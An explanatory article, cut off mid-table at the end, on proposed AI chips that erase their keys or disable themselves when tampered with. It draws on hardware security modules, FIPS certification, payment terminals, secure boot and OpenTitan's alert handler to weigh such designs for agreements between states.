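# AI chips that disable themselves when tampered with, without a remote command

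## What does it mean for an AI chip to disable itself?

A self-disabling AI chip is a proposed processor that would lock itself or erase its own secret keys when it detected tampering, without a remote command. Tampering could be, for example, a breach of the chip's housing or a change to its firmware, the low-level code that controls its basic functions. The idea comes from hardware security modules, sealed devices that store cryptographic keys for banks and other institutions and destroy those keys when somebody breaks in. Since 2024, researchers in AI governance have asked whether a similar response could protect the far larger and hotter chips that train and run AI models. Much of their interest is in agreements between rivals, where one side has to trust chips in the other side's buildings.

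### The chips, and why governments want to control them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor suited to the calculations that train and run AI models. The usual example is a data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the think tank CSIS, describes these chips as capable of massive parallel processing and fast access to memory, and distinguishes them from the GPUs in gaming computers. Developers link many of them together, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s to train a model.

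Computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which copy easily. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the case by describing computing power as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, a government can block the sale of a chip, and an observer can in principle count the operations a chip performs. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC dominates fabrication, and ASML dominates the most advanced manufacturing machines. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so rules for them would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

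Governments have several uses for such control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in late 2026, would require a way to track the location of exported chips, as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains. Regulators also want to measure how much computation developers use to train models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but Ansari points out that the authorities rely on developers' own figures. States that agreed to limit large training runs would want more reliable figures.

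In all these cases, the chip is on the premises of the party whose conduct is in doubt. O'Gara and colleagues stress that this differs greatly from ordinary chip security, whose designers have mostly tried to protect users from outsiders. Here the user may be the attacker, and may have months to work on the device in a laboratory.

### Firmware, keys, signatures and attestation

A rule about how a chip may operate has to be in its circuits or its firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that several components of an accelerator typically run their own firmware. An owner who could replace that firmware could delete any rule in it.

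Chips use cryptography to defend against unauthorised firmware. A cryptographic key is a long number that a device uses to scramble data or prove its origin. Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The holder of the private key combines it with a message to compute a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A manufacturer signs its firmware with a private key and builds the public key into every chip. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature and refuses to run code that fails the check, a procedure called secure boot.

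In attestation, the chip uses its own private attestation key to sign a statement of which chip it is and what firmware it is running. An outsider can send a random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that the owner cannot pass off an old statement as a new one. The H100 already has secure boot, attestation reports and keys fused into it at manufacture. But Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where customers share machines, and Ansari relays a warning that they do not protect the GPU's operation from physical attack.

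A chip's attestations can't be trusted once the key that signs them leaves the chip. An owner who extracted the key could load it into another device, which could then sign false statements that appear to come from the original chip. This risk is why there is interest in hardware that destroys the key before someone tampering with the chip can reach it.

### Sensing, a fixed rule, and no message

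A device that disables itself when tampered with detects the tampering on its own, for instance when a drill bit changes the electrical resistance of a mesh in its enclosure. It then responds by a rule its designers set in advance, with no message from outside and nobody judging the particular case.

"Without a message" has to mean both that no outside order can trigger the response and that no outside permission holds it back. The second condition rules out a chip that stops when its monthly authorisation fails to arrive. That chip follows a fixed rule and receives no order, but someone elsewhere can stop it by choosing not to send the authorisation.

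*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest published design, called flexHEG. It would place the AI chip and a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure, a barrier that detects attempts to get inside. The guarantee processor is an auxiliary chip that can check and enforce rules about how the AI chip operates. The tamper-detection and response circuits would be self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

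The guarantee processor, however, does accept messages. In one configuration, it would block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. "Self-disabling" describes one mechanism, and a chip that has it may also have others. A single server could, for example, combine a tamper response that no outsider can trigger with an update deadline that lets an outsider block the chip by withholding the update.

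"Disable" also covers a range of outcomes. A chip that erases only its attestation key can still calculate but can no longer prove anything about itself. One that erases its operating key, a secret it needs to start or do useful work, sits idle. Petrie and colleagues treat wiping secrets as the standard response and add the option of blowing microscopic fuses to leave the chip permanently inoperable. Secure boot is a milder measure, in which the chip will not run altered firmware but starts normally again once the owner restores the signed version.

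### Four neighbouring designs

In remote disablement, an outside party sends the chip an order to stop. In public debate, this is called a "kill switch". NVIDIA rejects kill switches outright in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, describing them as controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. Remote disablement can also fail in practice, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and, as Petrie and colleagues observe, can block a stop signal.

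Licence lapse avoids that weakness because the chip disables itself when no renewal arrives. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes operating licences in which a security module would make the chip's functioning depend on a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically.

A location-based lock puts the chip into a restricted mode unless it can confirm that it is in a permitted area. The chip exchanges timed signals with landmark servers at known positions. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. Location can also be verified without a lock. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, says the software it envisions would confirm a chip's approximate position and could not affect its operation.

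With tamper evidence alone, a chip keeps running after someone tampers with it. Seals or special packaging retain traces of the interference, which an inspector can later find quickly and cheaply.

| Design | Who decides | What must be communicated | What the owner can do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-triggered self-disablement | The designers, in advance | Nothing | Leave enclosure and firmware alone, or defeat the sensors |
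| Remote disablement | Whoever can issue the order, case by case | A stop order to the chip | Block the order |
| Licence lapse | The licence issuer, at each renewal | A new licence before the old one runs out | Meet the issuer's conditions, or defeat the licence check |
| Location-based lock | Whoever sets the permitted area and runs the landmarks | Timed signals between chip and landmarks | Keep the chip in the area, or fake its position |
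| Tamper evidence and inspection | Inspectors and those they report to, afterwards | The inspectors' findings | Leave the seals alone, hide the damage, or refuse entry |

The differences show up during an ordinary repair. Suppose a network card fails in a server with eight AI chips, and a technician slides the server out and opens it to replace the card.

Whether a repair makes chips disable themselves depends on what the secure enclosure surrounds. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a circuit board, several accelerators in a tray, or a whole rack. If each chip in a tray of eight has its own enclosure, a technician can repair the tray without disturbing any enclosure. If one enclosure surrounds the whole tray, opening it triggers the sensors and all eight chips lose their keys, even if the repair was authorized. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody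 can reopen after sealing, which would require operators to install spare chips and keep running with a few dead ones.

Under remote disablement, the repair has no effect by itself. A supplier who heard about it and became suspicious could send a stop order, and the data centre could try to block that order. Under a licence scheme, the server restarts and works until its licence expires, though the issuer might demand an explanation of the repair before renewing. A location-locked chip is still in the same hall, so it should pass its next check unless the new card is badly configured and delays the replies so much that the landmarks can no longer be used to confirm the chip's position. With tamper evidence, the technician breaks a seal and the chips keep working. Some weeks later, an inspector finds the broken seal and asks to see the maintenance log.

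Because inspection allows for honest repairs, the case for a harsher response depends on the kind of adversary. CNAS distinguishes covertly adversarial settings, where an attacker will spend heavily but wants to avoid discovery, from openly adversarial ones, where the attacker does not mind being discovered. Seals deter covert attackers but do little against a government that has decided to leave an agreement, strip the controls from its chips and begin a forbidden training run, because inspectors would report the tampering only after the controls were gone. Petrie and Aarne draw a similar line. They argue that tamper evidence is enough for checking claims about what chips have done, but that a promise about future use needs a response that disables the accelerator before anyone can get round the rules.

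### How the idea entered AI governance

The CNAS report of January 2024 focused on licences and verification, with physical protection in a supporting role. It recommended making chips tamper-evident as a next step and working towards full tamper-proofing in later generations. Self-disablement appeared as a research problem in its own right later that year in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of unsolved technical questions across the field. The paper described automatic responses ranging from zeroization (deliberately erasing stored secrets) to permanent self-destruction, and raised the question of how to reconcile such protection with the cooling and fast connections that AI accelerators require. According to the paper, there was limited evidence that tamper-proofing worked in practice.

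In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues drew on a workshop with hardware-security researchers to describe possible responses to tampering, such as deleting the key that a GPU needs to boot. They cautioned that much of the existing research concerned smart cards and microcontrollers, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts. The flexHEG reports, also from 2025, included a tamper response in a complete architecture for agreements between states, with large-scale deployment by 2027 as a design goal.

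Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 indicates how far off that goal was. It consolidates the proposals of the preceding four years into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each mechanism on a scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to rate inventions from bare concept (1) to proven system (9). Some mechanisms appear in more than one tier because a simple version is ready but a hardened one is not.

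| Feasibility tier | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, on-site inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires research and development | 2–3 | On-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training, flexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
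| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, on-chip networking limits |

The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mostly in the lower half of the table. Ansari also thinks time is short, because the relevant hardware needs 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely, and chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated enough for a few governments to mandate the hardware. The ratings are based on published literature, not new hardware tests, and use the more cautious judgement where sources disagreed.

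Self-disablement does not have its own row among the 20. It appears in the flexHEG entry and again under hardware off-switches, where Ansari groups tamper responses that blow fuses with circuits that halt when a licence runs out. Both need further research, so a shared rating is fair on engineering grounds. But the grouping hides a political difference, because an outsider can stop a chip by withholding its licence but has no such control over a tamper response. The high rating for inspection also needs some care, because it covers the inspectors' visit and not the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor their use.

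Ansari rates remote disablement as needing research on the technical side and speculative on the political side. Authority to switch off other countries' chips would give a few chip-producing states, currently chiefly the United States, leverage that importing states would resist. A chip that responds only to tampering has no channel through which anyone could send an order to switch it off. It remains an open question whether removing that channel also removes the power to coerce.

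## How do hardware security modules detect intrusion and erase their keys?

A hardware security module keeps its most important keys in memory that loses its contents without power. Sensors surround that memory, and when one of them detects an intrusion, a circuit cuts the memory's power, which erases the keys. A small battery powers the memory, sensors and circuit, so the device can respond even when it is unplugged in storage or after a theft.

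### From the operator's lever to the sensor

People destroyed keys to keep them from enemies before electronic computers existed. The key to a mechanical cipher machine was the position of its wheels or switches, so anyone who captured a machine with the key still set could decipher messages sent with that key. Operators cleared the settings at the end of a session, or immediately if they were about to lose the machine. They often turned everything to zero, or to the letter O on machines with letters, which is where the word "zeroization" comes from. Some machines had a button or lever that cleared the settings in one step.

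A lever only works if a loyal operator is present and notices the danger in time. A bank can't count on that, because its device runs unattended and the thief may be an employee. By the late 1990s, IBM researchers had spent more than fifteen years building devices that needed no operator. In August 1997, the company began selling one, the IBM 4758, a card that plugged into a server and held both secret keys and the programs that used them.

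Smith and Weingart (1998), two of the coprocessor's designers, explain in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* why they did not rely on seals. They feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The customer who unpacked the card would probably lack the skill to check it, and might even be the attacker. They also doubted that any affordable casing could keep a determined attacker out, so they used a tough casing to make intrusion difficult enough that the sensors would catch it.

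### Inside an IBM coprocessor

An attacker has to get a probe to the memory chip to read a key directly. The designers of the 4758 wrapped the whole circuit in several layers of flexible sheets that carry a grid of conductors. A monitoring circuit detects a break in the grid, a short circuit, a change in conductivity or accidental contact between layers. The wrapped package sits in a hard resin. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the resin, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly remove the resin without damaging them. A thin flat cable comes out between the folds of the wrapping, because a standard connector would leave a hole.

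An attacker might also try to stop the erasure before touching the mesh. At low temperatures, the memory that holds the keys can retain its contents after losing power, so they could freeze the card and then drill into it. Ionising radiation has a similar effect. The 4758 therefore erased its keys if the temperature fell below a set level or if it detected significant radiation. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* lists temperature, radiation, voltage and physical penetration as the types of attack the card was designed to detect.

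Too much or too little voltage can cause a processor to make errors, and an error at the right moment may let an attacker skip a security check. Irregular clock signals can do the same, so the card generates its clock signal internally. A memory bit that keeps the same value for years can leave a lasting imprint in its cell, so Smith and Weingart had the card's software periodically invert the stored data.

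When a sensor reading crosses its limit, the response circuit connects the memory's power supply to ground. It also isolates the memory's data and control lines, because current entering through them could preserve the contents. Finally, it holds the processor in reset so that the card stops working. The erasure doesn't rely on the processor, because software would be too slow and an attacker might already have disabled the processor.

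Later cards have kept this principle. According to its security policy, the IBM 4769, a successor to the 4758, clears its most valuable secrets in less than a millisecond (IBM, 2021). Under a later policy for a different firmware version, only the card's hardware can start this erasure, which it does in response to tampering and without involving the application firmware (IBM, 2023).

The 4769's administrators can also command it to erase the keys of one application or one user group, and the card checks their digital signatures before erasing anything. Like flexHEG, the 4769 combines functions that run on command with a tamper response that doesn't depend on commands.

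### Why it is enough to erase one short key

A bank may have far more keys and records than a card can hold, so the card encrypts them under a master key and stores the encrypted versions on ordinary disks. Only the master key has to stay in protected memory. Smith and Weingart describe this as a way to extend secure storage beyond the card. The 4769 works the same way, exporting its users' keys only in encrypted form.

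Without the master key, the encrypted data are useless. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, and a trillion computers, each testing a trillion keys per second, would need more than 10<sup>45</sup> years to try them all. Erasing the 32-byte key therefore protects the data as well as destroying every disk would, and it is much faster. Overwriting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, and a thief who cut the power after the first second would still have almost all the data.

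These defenses assume that the attacker can't find another copy of the master key. Banks need copies because they could otherwise lose all their data when one card fails. The 4769 lets administrators split a key into several parts and store them separately. Rebuilding the key takes a set number of parts, and any fewer reveal nothing about it. If a card erases itself, the bank can load the parts into a new card.

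### Why the card needs a battery

The protected memory is static RAM, which can be erased quickly because it holds data only while it has power. Flash memory, the kind used in USB sticks, keeps its contents without power, but it takes longer to erase and needs power to do so.

The battery preserves the keys when the server is off and powers the sensors and the response circuit. Without the battery, a thief could unplug the card, take it to a laboratory and drill through a mesh that no longer detected anything. Removing the battery doesn't help the thief, because the memory then loses the keys. Some newer enclosures need no battery because they derive the key from the physical structure of the barrier.

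### Which events end the card's life

IBM (2021) warns in the 4769's installation manual that triggering any tamper sensor, even by accident, makes the card permanently inoperable. The security policies are more precise and distinguish a "hard tamper", which destroys the keys, from a "soft tamper", which only resets the card. The table lists both, along with the erasure that administrators can order.

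| Event on the IBM 4769 | Keys | Card afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Break or short circuit in the mesh | Erased | Permanently inoperable |
| Temperature below about −38°C or above about 90°C | Erased | Permanently inoperable |
| More than 6.28 volts on the 5-volt supply, or more than 4.2 on the 3.3-volt supply or battery | Erased | Permanently inoperable |
| Battery below 2.4 volts | Erased | Permanently inoperable |
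| Attempt to reconfigure the tamper controller | Erased | Permanently inoperable |
| Temperature below about 0°C or above about 83°C, but within the limits above | Kept | In reset until the temperature is normal |
| 5-volt supply below 4.76 volts, or between 5.89 and 6.28 | Kept | In reset until the voltage is normal |
| Reset by the host server | Kept | Restarts |
| Erasure ordered by an administrator | Chosen user keys erased | Usable with new keys |

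The card can't recover from a hard tamper because it loses its device key, which it needs to start. The 4758 generated this key internally as the last step of manufacturing. The factory then signed a certificate for the matching public key so outsiders could check that the card was genuine. The device key never leaves the card. This design protects the card against tampering during delivery, but it requires the sensors to be active from the factory onwards.

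The owner therefore has to handle the card carefully. IBM allows shipping temperatures down to −34°C, but given the sensor's tolerance, erasure could begin at −35°C. The company recommends the original packaging, with foam and bags of insulating gel, for cards that will travel in an aircraft hold or sit in a parked vehicle. To change the two coin-cell batteries, a technician first has to supply power through a USB cable and keep it connected.

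IBM had similar rules for the older 4764, which replaced the 4758. The card could erase itself if its battery circuit touched metal, so IBM told owners not to lay it on a conductive surface. IBM also warned that the card could disable itself if shipping or storage conditions went outside the specified limits. In a replacement procedure from IBM (2009), technicians deliberately disable the old card by removing both batteries.

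After accidents like these, the manufacturer might want to revive the erased card, but Smith and Weingart considered this problem basically unsolvable. An attacker might open a card, modify it and reassemble it perfectly. Only the secrets in protected memory could distinguish the modified card from an intact one, and both cards would have lost them. The designers devised a way for a trusted authority to revive a card, with a new certificate warning that its history was uncertain. The product's support team decided not to offer this, because checking a card was difficult and a mistake could be serious.

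Other manufacturers are less strict. The Luna PCIe module from the French company Thales treats overheating, removing the card and opening the server's chassis as tamper events. According to Thales' *Security in Operation*, the module then locks, but under the default settings the customer's security officer can clear the alarm and return it to service. Customers can instead set the module to decommission itself. The default suits a company that trusts its security officer, but it would be useless in an agreement between rival states, because the officer would work for the party under suspicion.

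### What levels 3 and 4 of the standard require

Buyers can't easily test such claims themselves, so they rely on certification. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US government applies to equipment that protects its sensitive data. Accredited laboratories test each product, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run by the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, issues the certificates. Ezurio's *FIPS Cryptographic Modules* explains that the current version, FIPS 140-3, builds on the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012. The standard has four levels. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* describes level 1 as basic software and level 4 as fully hardened hardware that also withstands environmental attacks.

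At level 3, a hardware module needs a strong enclosure or hard coating that shows signs of any attempt to get through it. If the module has a door or removable cover, opening it must erase the unprotected keys. To meet the standard's requirements for extreme temperatures and voltages, the manufacturer can either include sensors that respond to them or have a laboratory show that they don't compromise the module.

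Level 4 requires a sensing envelope around the whole module that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys immediately. The module must also have built-in temperature and voltage protection and defences against deliberately induced errors. Unlike a level 4 module, a level 3 module can meet the standard without detecting a drill that goes through a solid wall. Level 4 is the relevant comparison for AI chips in the hands of a well-equipped adversary.

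In October 1998, Smith and Weingart noted that no device had yet achieved level 4 under the original standard, FIPS 140-1. Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that the 4758 became the first to do so. Later IBM cards, including the 4767, the 4769 and the newer 4770, reached level 4 under the next version, FIPS 140-2.

These certificates expire, which affects what agencies may buy but does not make the cards easier to break into. CMVP planned to move all FIPS 140-2 modules to a historical list after 21 September 2026, which would let government agencies keep them only in existing systems. NIST's *Certificate #3164* shows that the 4767 was already on that list. Sec-certs' *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* and NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023), for the 4770, both give 21 September 2026 as the end date. IBM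 has applied for FIPS 140-3 certification of the 4770, but two versions of the card were still under review on 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026).

Even a valid level 4 certificate does not cover some attacks. The IBM certificates mark "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. Under FIPS 140-2, this category included attempts to deduce a key from a device's power consumption or timing, which an attacker may be able to measure without breaching the mesh. The certificates are therefore not evidence that the cards resist such attacks, although the cards may well do so.

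A government also can't learn from a certificate how long a rival's best laboratory would need to break the module. Smith and Weingart called physical security a race between defender and attacker, and wrote that no provably tamper-proof system existed. They added that their own team had been unable to break the 4758, which is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the team had built the device.

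### Payment terminals

The card terminal in a shop erases its own keys when it detects tampering. The terminal stores the keys that it uses to encrypt the customer's PIN as soon as the customer types it. Tens of millions of these terminals are in use, and they cost far less than a bank's security module.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded, sets requirements for payment terminals in its PIN Transaction Security standard. A terminal has to detect physical intrusion, stop working immediately and irrecoverably erase its sensitive data. The manufacturer has to consider drills, lasers, solvents and attempts to open or split the casing. Laboratories score possible attacks by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment needed, and a terminal passes only if the easiest attack the laboratory can identify scores high enough.

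A shop's card terminal holds secrets that protect customers and banks. A dishonest shopkeeper could profit by hiding a device in it to record PINs, so the terminal has to resist tampering by the shopkeeper. Postage meters also have to resist their users, who might otherwise be able to print postage without paying. NIST's list includes the security modules for meters made by Pitney Bowes and Quadient. Smith and Weingart give the example of electronic cash, where a customer who can alter the balance stored on their device can create money.

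Payment terminals are mass-market devices that already constrain the people who hold them. They are probably the best precedent for a self-disabling AI chip, though the stakes are much lower for terminals. A compromised terminal exposes one shop's customers, and the bank can stop accepting transactions from it. A government that found a reliable way to defeat one AI chip's protections could use the same method on thousands of others and train a model that the agreement was meant to prevent. It could therefore justify spending far more on the attack than any shopkeeper could.

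### How AI chips and their owners differ

The IBM 4769 is about 17 centimetres long and 6 centimetres wide, and draws at most about 23 watts. The 4758 typically drew only 7 watts. An Nvidia H100 can draw 700 watts, and some newer accelerators can draw more than 1,000. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which a mesh and a thick layer of resin would trap. Heat already limited processor speed in the early IBM cards.

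The connections are also a problem. The 4758 exchanged data with its server through one thin cable between the folds of its mesh. An AI accelerator needs very fast links to its memory and to other accelerators, heavy power cables, and a path for cooling air or liquid. Each of these may require an opening in the enclosure. Engineers may be able to solve these problems, but not just by scaling up the IBM design.

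A bank that owns a security module also wants the keys to stay secret. It keeps the module in a locked room at a suitable temperature, replaces the batteries on time, and has good reason to investigate if the module reports tampering. An attacker has to get past the bank's guards before reaching the mesh, so the tamper response only has to work in the rare case that all these precautions fail.

In an agreement on AI, the chips' owner may be the attacker. A state that wanted to evade the rules could ruin dozens of chips while looking for a method that worked, and accept the loss of computing power. A bank can tolerate erasure because it has a backup of its keys, but a chip's owner could not be allowed a spare copy of the operating key, because erasing the original would then achieve little. An honest owner whose chip erased its key by accident would therefore need someone else's help to get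 it running again.

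## How does a chip notice that its firmware has been changed, and what can it do?

Each time a chip starts, it can compute a short fingerprint of its firmware and check it against something the owner can't change. This requires no sensors, battery or outside message. If the check fails, the chip can refuse to start, load an intact copy of the firmware, or withhold or erase a cryptographic key. Standards for ordinary computers favour responses that let the owner get the machine working again, but an agreement between rivals might need harsher ones.

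### Secure boot, step by step

The fingerprint is a hash, a fixed-length number that a standard formula computes from a file of any size. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

In secure boot, the chip checks the manufacturer's signature on this hash, using a public key fixed in read-only memory or microscopic fuses. The firmware and its signature often sit in ordinary flash memory, which the owner may be able to rewrite. When the chip powers up, it goes through four steps:

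1. The processor runs a small program from read-only memory.
2. This program reads the firmware and computes its hash.
3. It uses the fixed public key to check whether the signature matches the hash.
4. If they match, the chip runs the firmware. Otherwise it refuses.

An owner who edits the firmware changes its hash, so the old signature no longer matches. The owner can't make a new signature without the private key, and can't substitute another public key because the genuine one is fixed in the chip. Some devices save space by storing only a hash of the public key. The full key then arrives with the firmware, and the device checks it against the stored hash before using it. NIST's 2017 draft of its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* describes both arrangements for firmware updates.

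Firmware often loads in stages, with each stage checking the next before handing over control. Nothing checks the first program, so all the later checks depend on it. Storing that program in read-only memory prevents the owner from changing it, but also prevents the manufacturer from fixing a mistake in it.

Attackers have defeated secure boot on many kinds of device, so a successful check is good evidence that the firmware is genuine, but not proof. Firmware that passes may still be harmful, because the chip will run anything the holder of the private key has signed. The check happens at start-up, so a server that runs for months without restarting needs further checks to catch changes made in the meantime.

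### Old firmware with a valid signature

Secure boot alone lets an owner reinstall old firmware, because the old firmware's signature normally stays valid. Suppose version 5 of an AI chip's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner switch off a usage limit, and the manufacturer fixes it in version 6. The owner could reinstall version 5 and exploit the flaw.

Rollback protection prevents a return to older firmware. The chip can store a minimum version number that can only increase. Once the owner installs version 6, for example, the chip raises the minimum to 6 and refuses version 5. Samsung's PCs also check the version of new firmware to prevent rollback, according to Samsung Knox's *NIST requirements*.

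Makers of ordinary computers may want exceptions that let owners restore an older version, because a new one sometimes malfunctions. The NIST draft allows for this and gives the example of requiring somebody to be physically present. This is a sensible safeguard against remote attackers, because malware can't press a button on the machine. But the draft warns that updates authorised in this way leave a device open to rogue administrators and anyone else with physical access. An AI chip under an agreement between rivals could not have this exception, because its owner would control physical access to it.

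### Keys that depend on the firmware

In measured boot, the chip hashes each piece of firmware before running it and keeps the result, called a measurement. It can later include the measurement in an attestation. Measured boot alone doesn't stop altered firmware from running.

A chip can limit what changed firmware does by tying a key to the firmware's measurement, which engineers call sealing. Many computers have a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that can store a key and release it only when the measurements have the expected values. Simpler devices can calculate the key from the measurement each time they start, so they don't have to store the key or a list of approved measurements.

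Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) standardises this calculation for devices without a TPM. The engine, DICE for short, is a mechanism that runs before the firmware. Each device has its own secret number, *S*, which only DICE can read. One of the permitted formulas for the key is:

*K* = HMAC(*S*, H(*F*))

Here *F* is the first code that runs after DICE, and H(*F*) is its hash. HMAC is a standard function that mixes a secret with a message so that nobody can recover the secret from the result. After computing *K*, DICE blocks access to *S*, erases any traces of *S* from working memory and passes *K* to the firmware.

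Suppose the firmware consists only of the word "hello". The common hash function SHA-256 turns it into 64 hexadecimal digits. Somebody then capitalizes the first letter, which changes one byte.

| | Original firmware | Altered firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Content | hello | Hello |
| Hash begins with | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 |
| Key that the chip computes | *K*<sub>1</sub> = HMAC(*S*, 2cf24dba…) | *K*<sub>2</sub> = HMAC(*S*, 185f8db3…) |
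| File encrypted under *K*<sub>1</sub> | Readable | Unreadable |

The altered firmware receives *K*<sub>2</sub>, which can't decrypt the file. The chip has erased nothing, so the file is still in storage and *S* is still in the chip. The altered firmware can't compute *K*<sub>1</sub> itself because it has no access to *S*, even if it includes a copy of the original hash, which isn't secret. If the owner reinstalls "hello", the chip computes *K*<sub>1</sub> again and the file becomes readable.

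A designer could protect an AI chip's operating key in the same way, by encrypting it under *K*<sub>1</sub>. A chip with altered firmware then could not do useful work until the owner restored the original firmware, and disabling it would not require a remote command.

Attackers could get around this protection through the debug connections that engineers use to look inside a running chip. Trusted Computing Group therefore requires that DICE not reveal the secret *S* while debugging is enabled. A chip can meet this requirement by returning a string of zeros instead.

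A legitimate security patch also changes the hash, so the patched chip can't read its old data. Manufacturers can make this happen less often by keeping the first code small and rarely changing it. But then *K* stays the same when somebody alters the code that loads later, unless the chip measures that code too.

OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, handles patches by deriving two sets of keys. The *Theory of Operation* for its key manager describes attestation keys, which change with the software, and sealing keys, which should survive an update because they depend on the authority behind the software rather than its exact content. An AI chip built this way would keep its operating key through a patch. The disadvantage for the owner is that the authority could replace the firmware with something quite different and still have access to the key.

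### Refuse, restore, withhold or erase

The four responses differ mainly in what the owner loses, whether the owner is honest and has corrupted firmware or is dishonest and trying to get around the rules.

| Response | What happens to the altered firmware | What an honest owner needs to recover | What a failed attempt costs a dishonest owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | It doesn't run | A signed copy to install | A restart |
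| Restore a good copy | The chip replaces it | Little or nothing | A restart |
| Withhold a key | It runs without the protected data or functions | The original firmware | A restart |
| Erase a key for good | It loses the key, and so does any firmware installed later | A new key from an authorised source, or a new chip | A chip |

The main argument for erasure, shown in the last column, is that every failed test uses up a chip. If the chip only restarts after a failed test, an owner can try thousands of altered versions of the firmware on it.

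The final version of NIST's guidelines (Regenscheid, 2018), by contrast, aims at protection, detection and recovery. According to its abstract, an attack on firmware could leave a system inoperable, perhaps permanently. Under the 2017 draft, which covers GPUs among other devices, a device that detects corrupted firmware must be able to start restoring an authentic version, and an attack that corrupts the firmware must not by itself make it unrecoverable. A spare copy should be protected separately from the running firmware. Devices that can't recover may alert an administrator or stop working until somebody repairs them.

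These requirements concern firmware and settings, so they don't forbid a chip from erasing a key. But a chip that made itself useless after a failed firmware check would defeat their purpose. NIST lists programming errors, power failures, stray alpha particles and deliberate attacks among the causes of corruption. A failed signature check shows only that the firmware is not what the manufacturer signed, not which of these causes changed it.

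Erasing a chip's operating key in response to tampering could also help an attacker. Suppose malware can't run altered firmware but can write one wrong byte into the memory where the firmware is stored. This would do very little to a chip that restores a good copy, but it would make a chip that erases its key useless. Somebody who broke into a data centre's network might then be able to disable thousands of chips from another country, using the tamper response as the remote off-switch that the designers had left out.

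Erasing the key also adds less protection against altered firmware than against drilling. Someone drilling into the chip may be about to read the key, but firmware that fails secure boot never runs, so it can't read the key. It therefore seems better for the chip to refuse altered firmware or withhold the key from it, and to erase the key only when there are signs of interference with the circuits that check the firmware.

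Restoring a good copy has drawbacks too. The NIST draft warns that a device might restore the same version that the attacker broke into, and be attacked and restored repeatedly. Overwriting the altered firmware can also destroy evidence, so the draft recommends saving a copy of it first where practical. Under an agreement between states, inspectors would want that copy because it could help them distinguish a random error from an attempt to remove a usage limit.

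### OpenTitan's alert handler

OpenTitan is a detailed public example of a chip that responds to threats by itself. Its alert handler is a circuit that collects warnings, called alerts, from the rest of the chip. OpenTitan's *Alert Handler Technical Specification* reserves alerts for events that should never happen and might affect security. Examples include errors in stored data, illegal operations on the cryptographic circuits, and unusual readings from voltage or temperature sensors.

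The alert handler first interrupts the processor, which should run software to deal with the problem. But an attacker may have taken over the processor or stopped it from responding, so the alert handler can also act through its own wiring. This is called escalation.

Each alert belongs to one of four classes, A to D, unless the chip's software disables it. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the alert handler, a class can escalate if the number of alerts exceeds a set limit or if the processor fails to deal with an interrupt before a deadline. A timer then takes the chip through up to four phases. In one example, the sixteenth alert starts phases of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million clock cycles. On a chip running at 100 million cycles per second, the sequence would last about 11 milliseconds.

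On an OpenTitan chip, software can stop an escalation by clearing its counter, unless the chip's settings prevent this. A chip designed to resist its owner would need those settings to block clearing, and to be locked before any of the owner's software ran.

The general design lets the chip's builder choose the action in each phase. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module*, a design document for the program that runs first, lists the actions for the project's first chip and suggests default timings for the two most serious classes.

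| Phase | Action | Suggested length for classes A and B |
|---|---|---|
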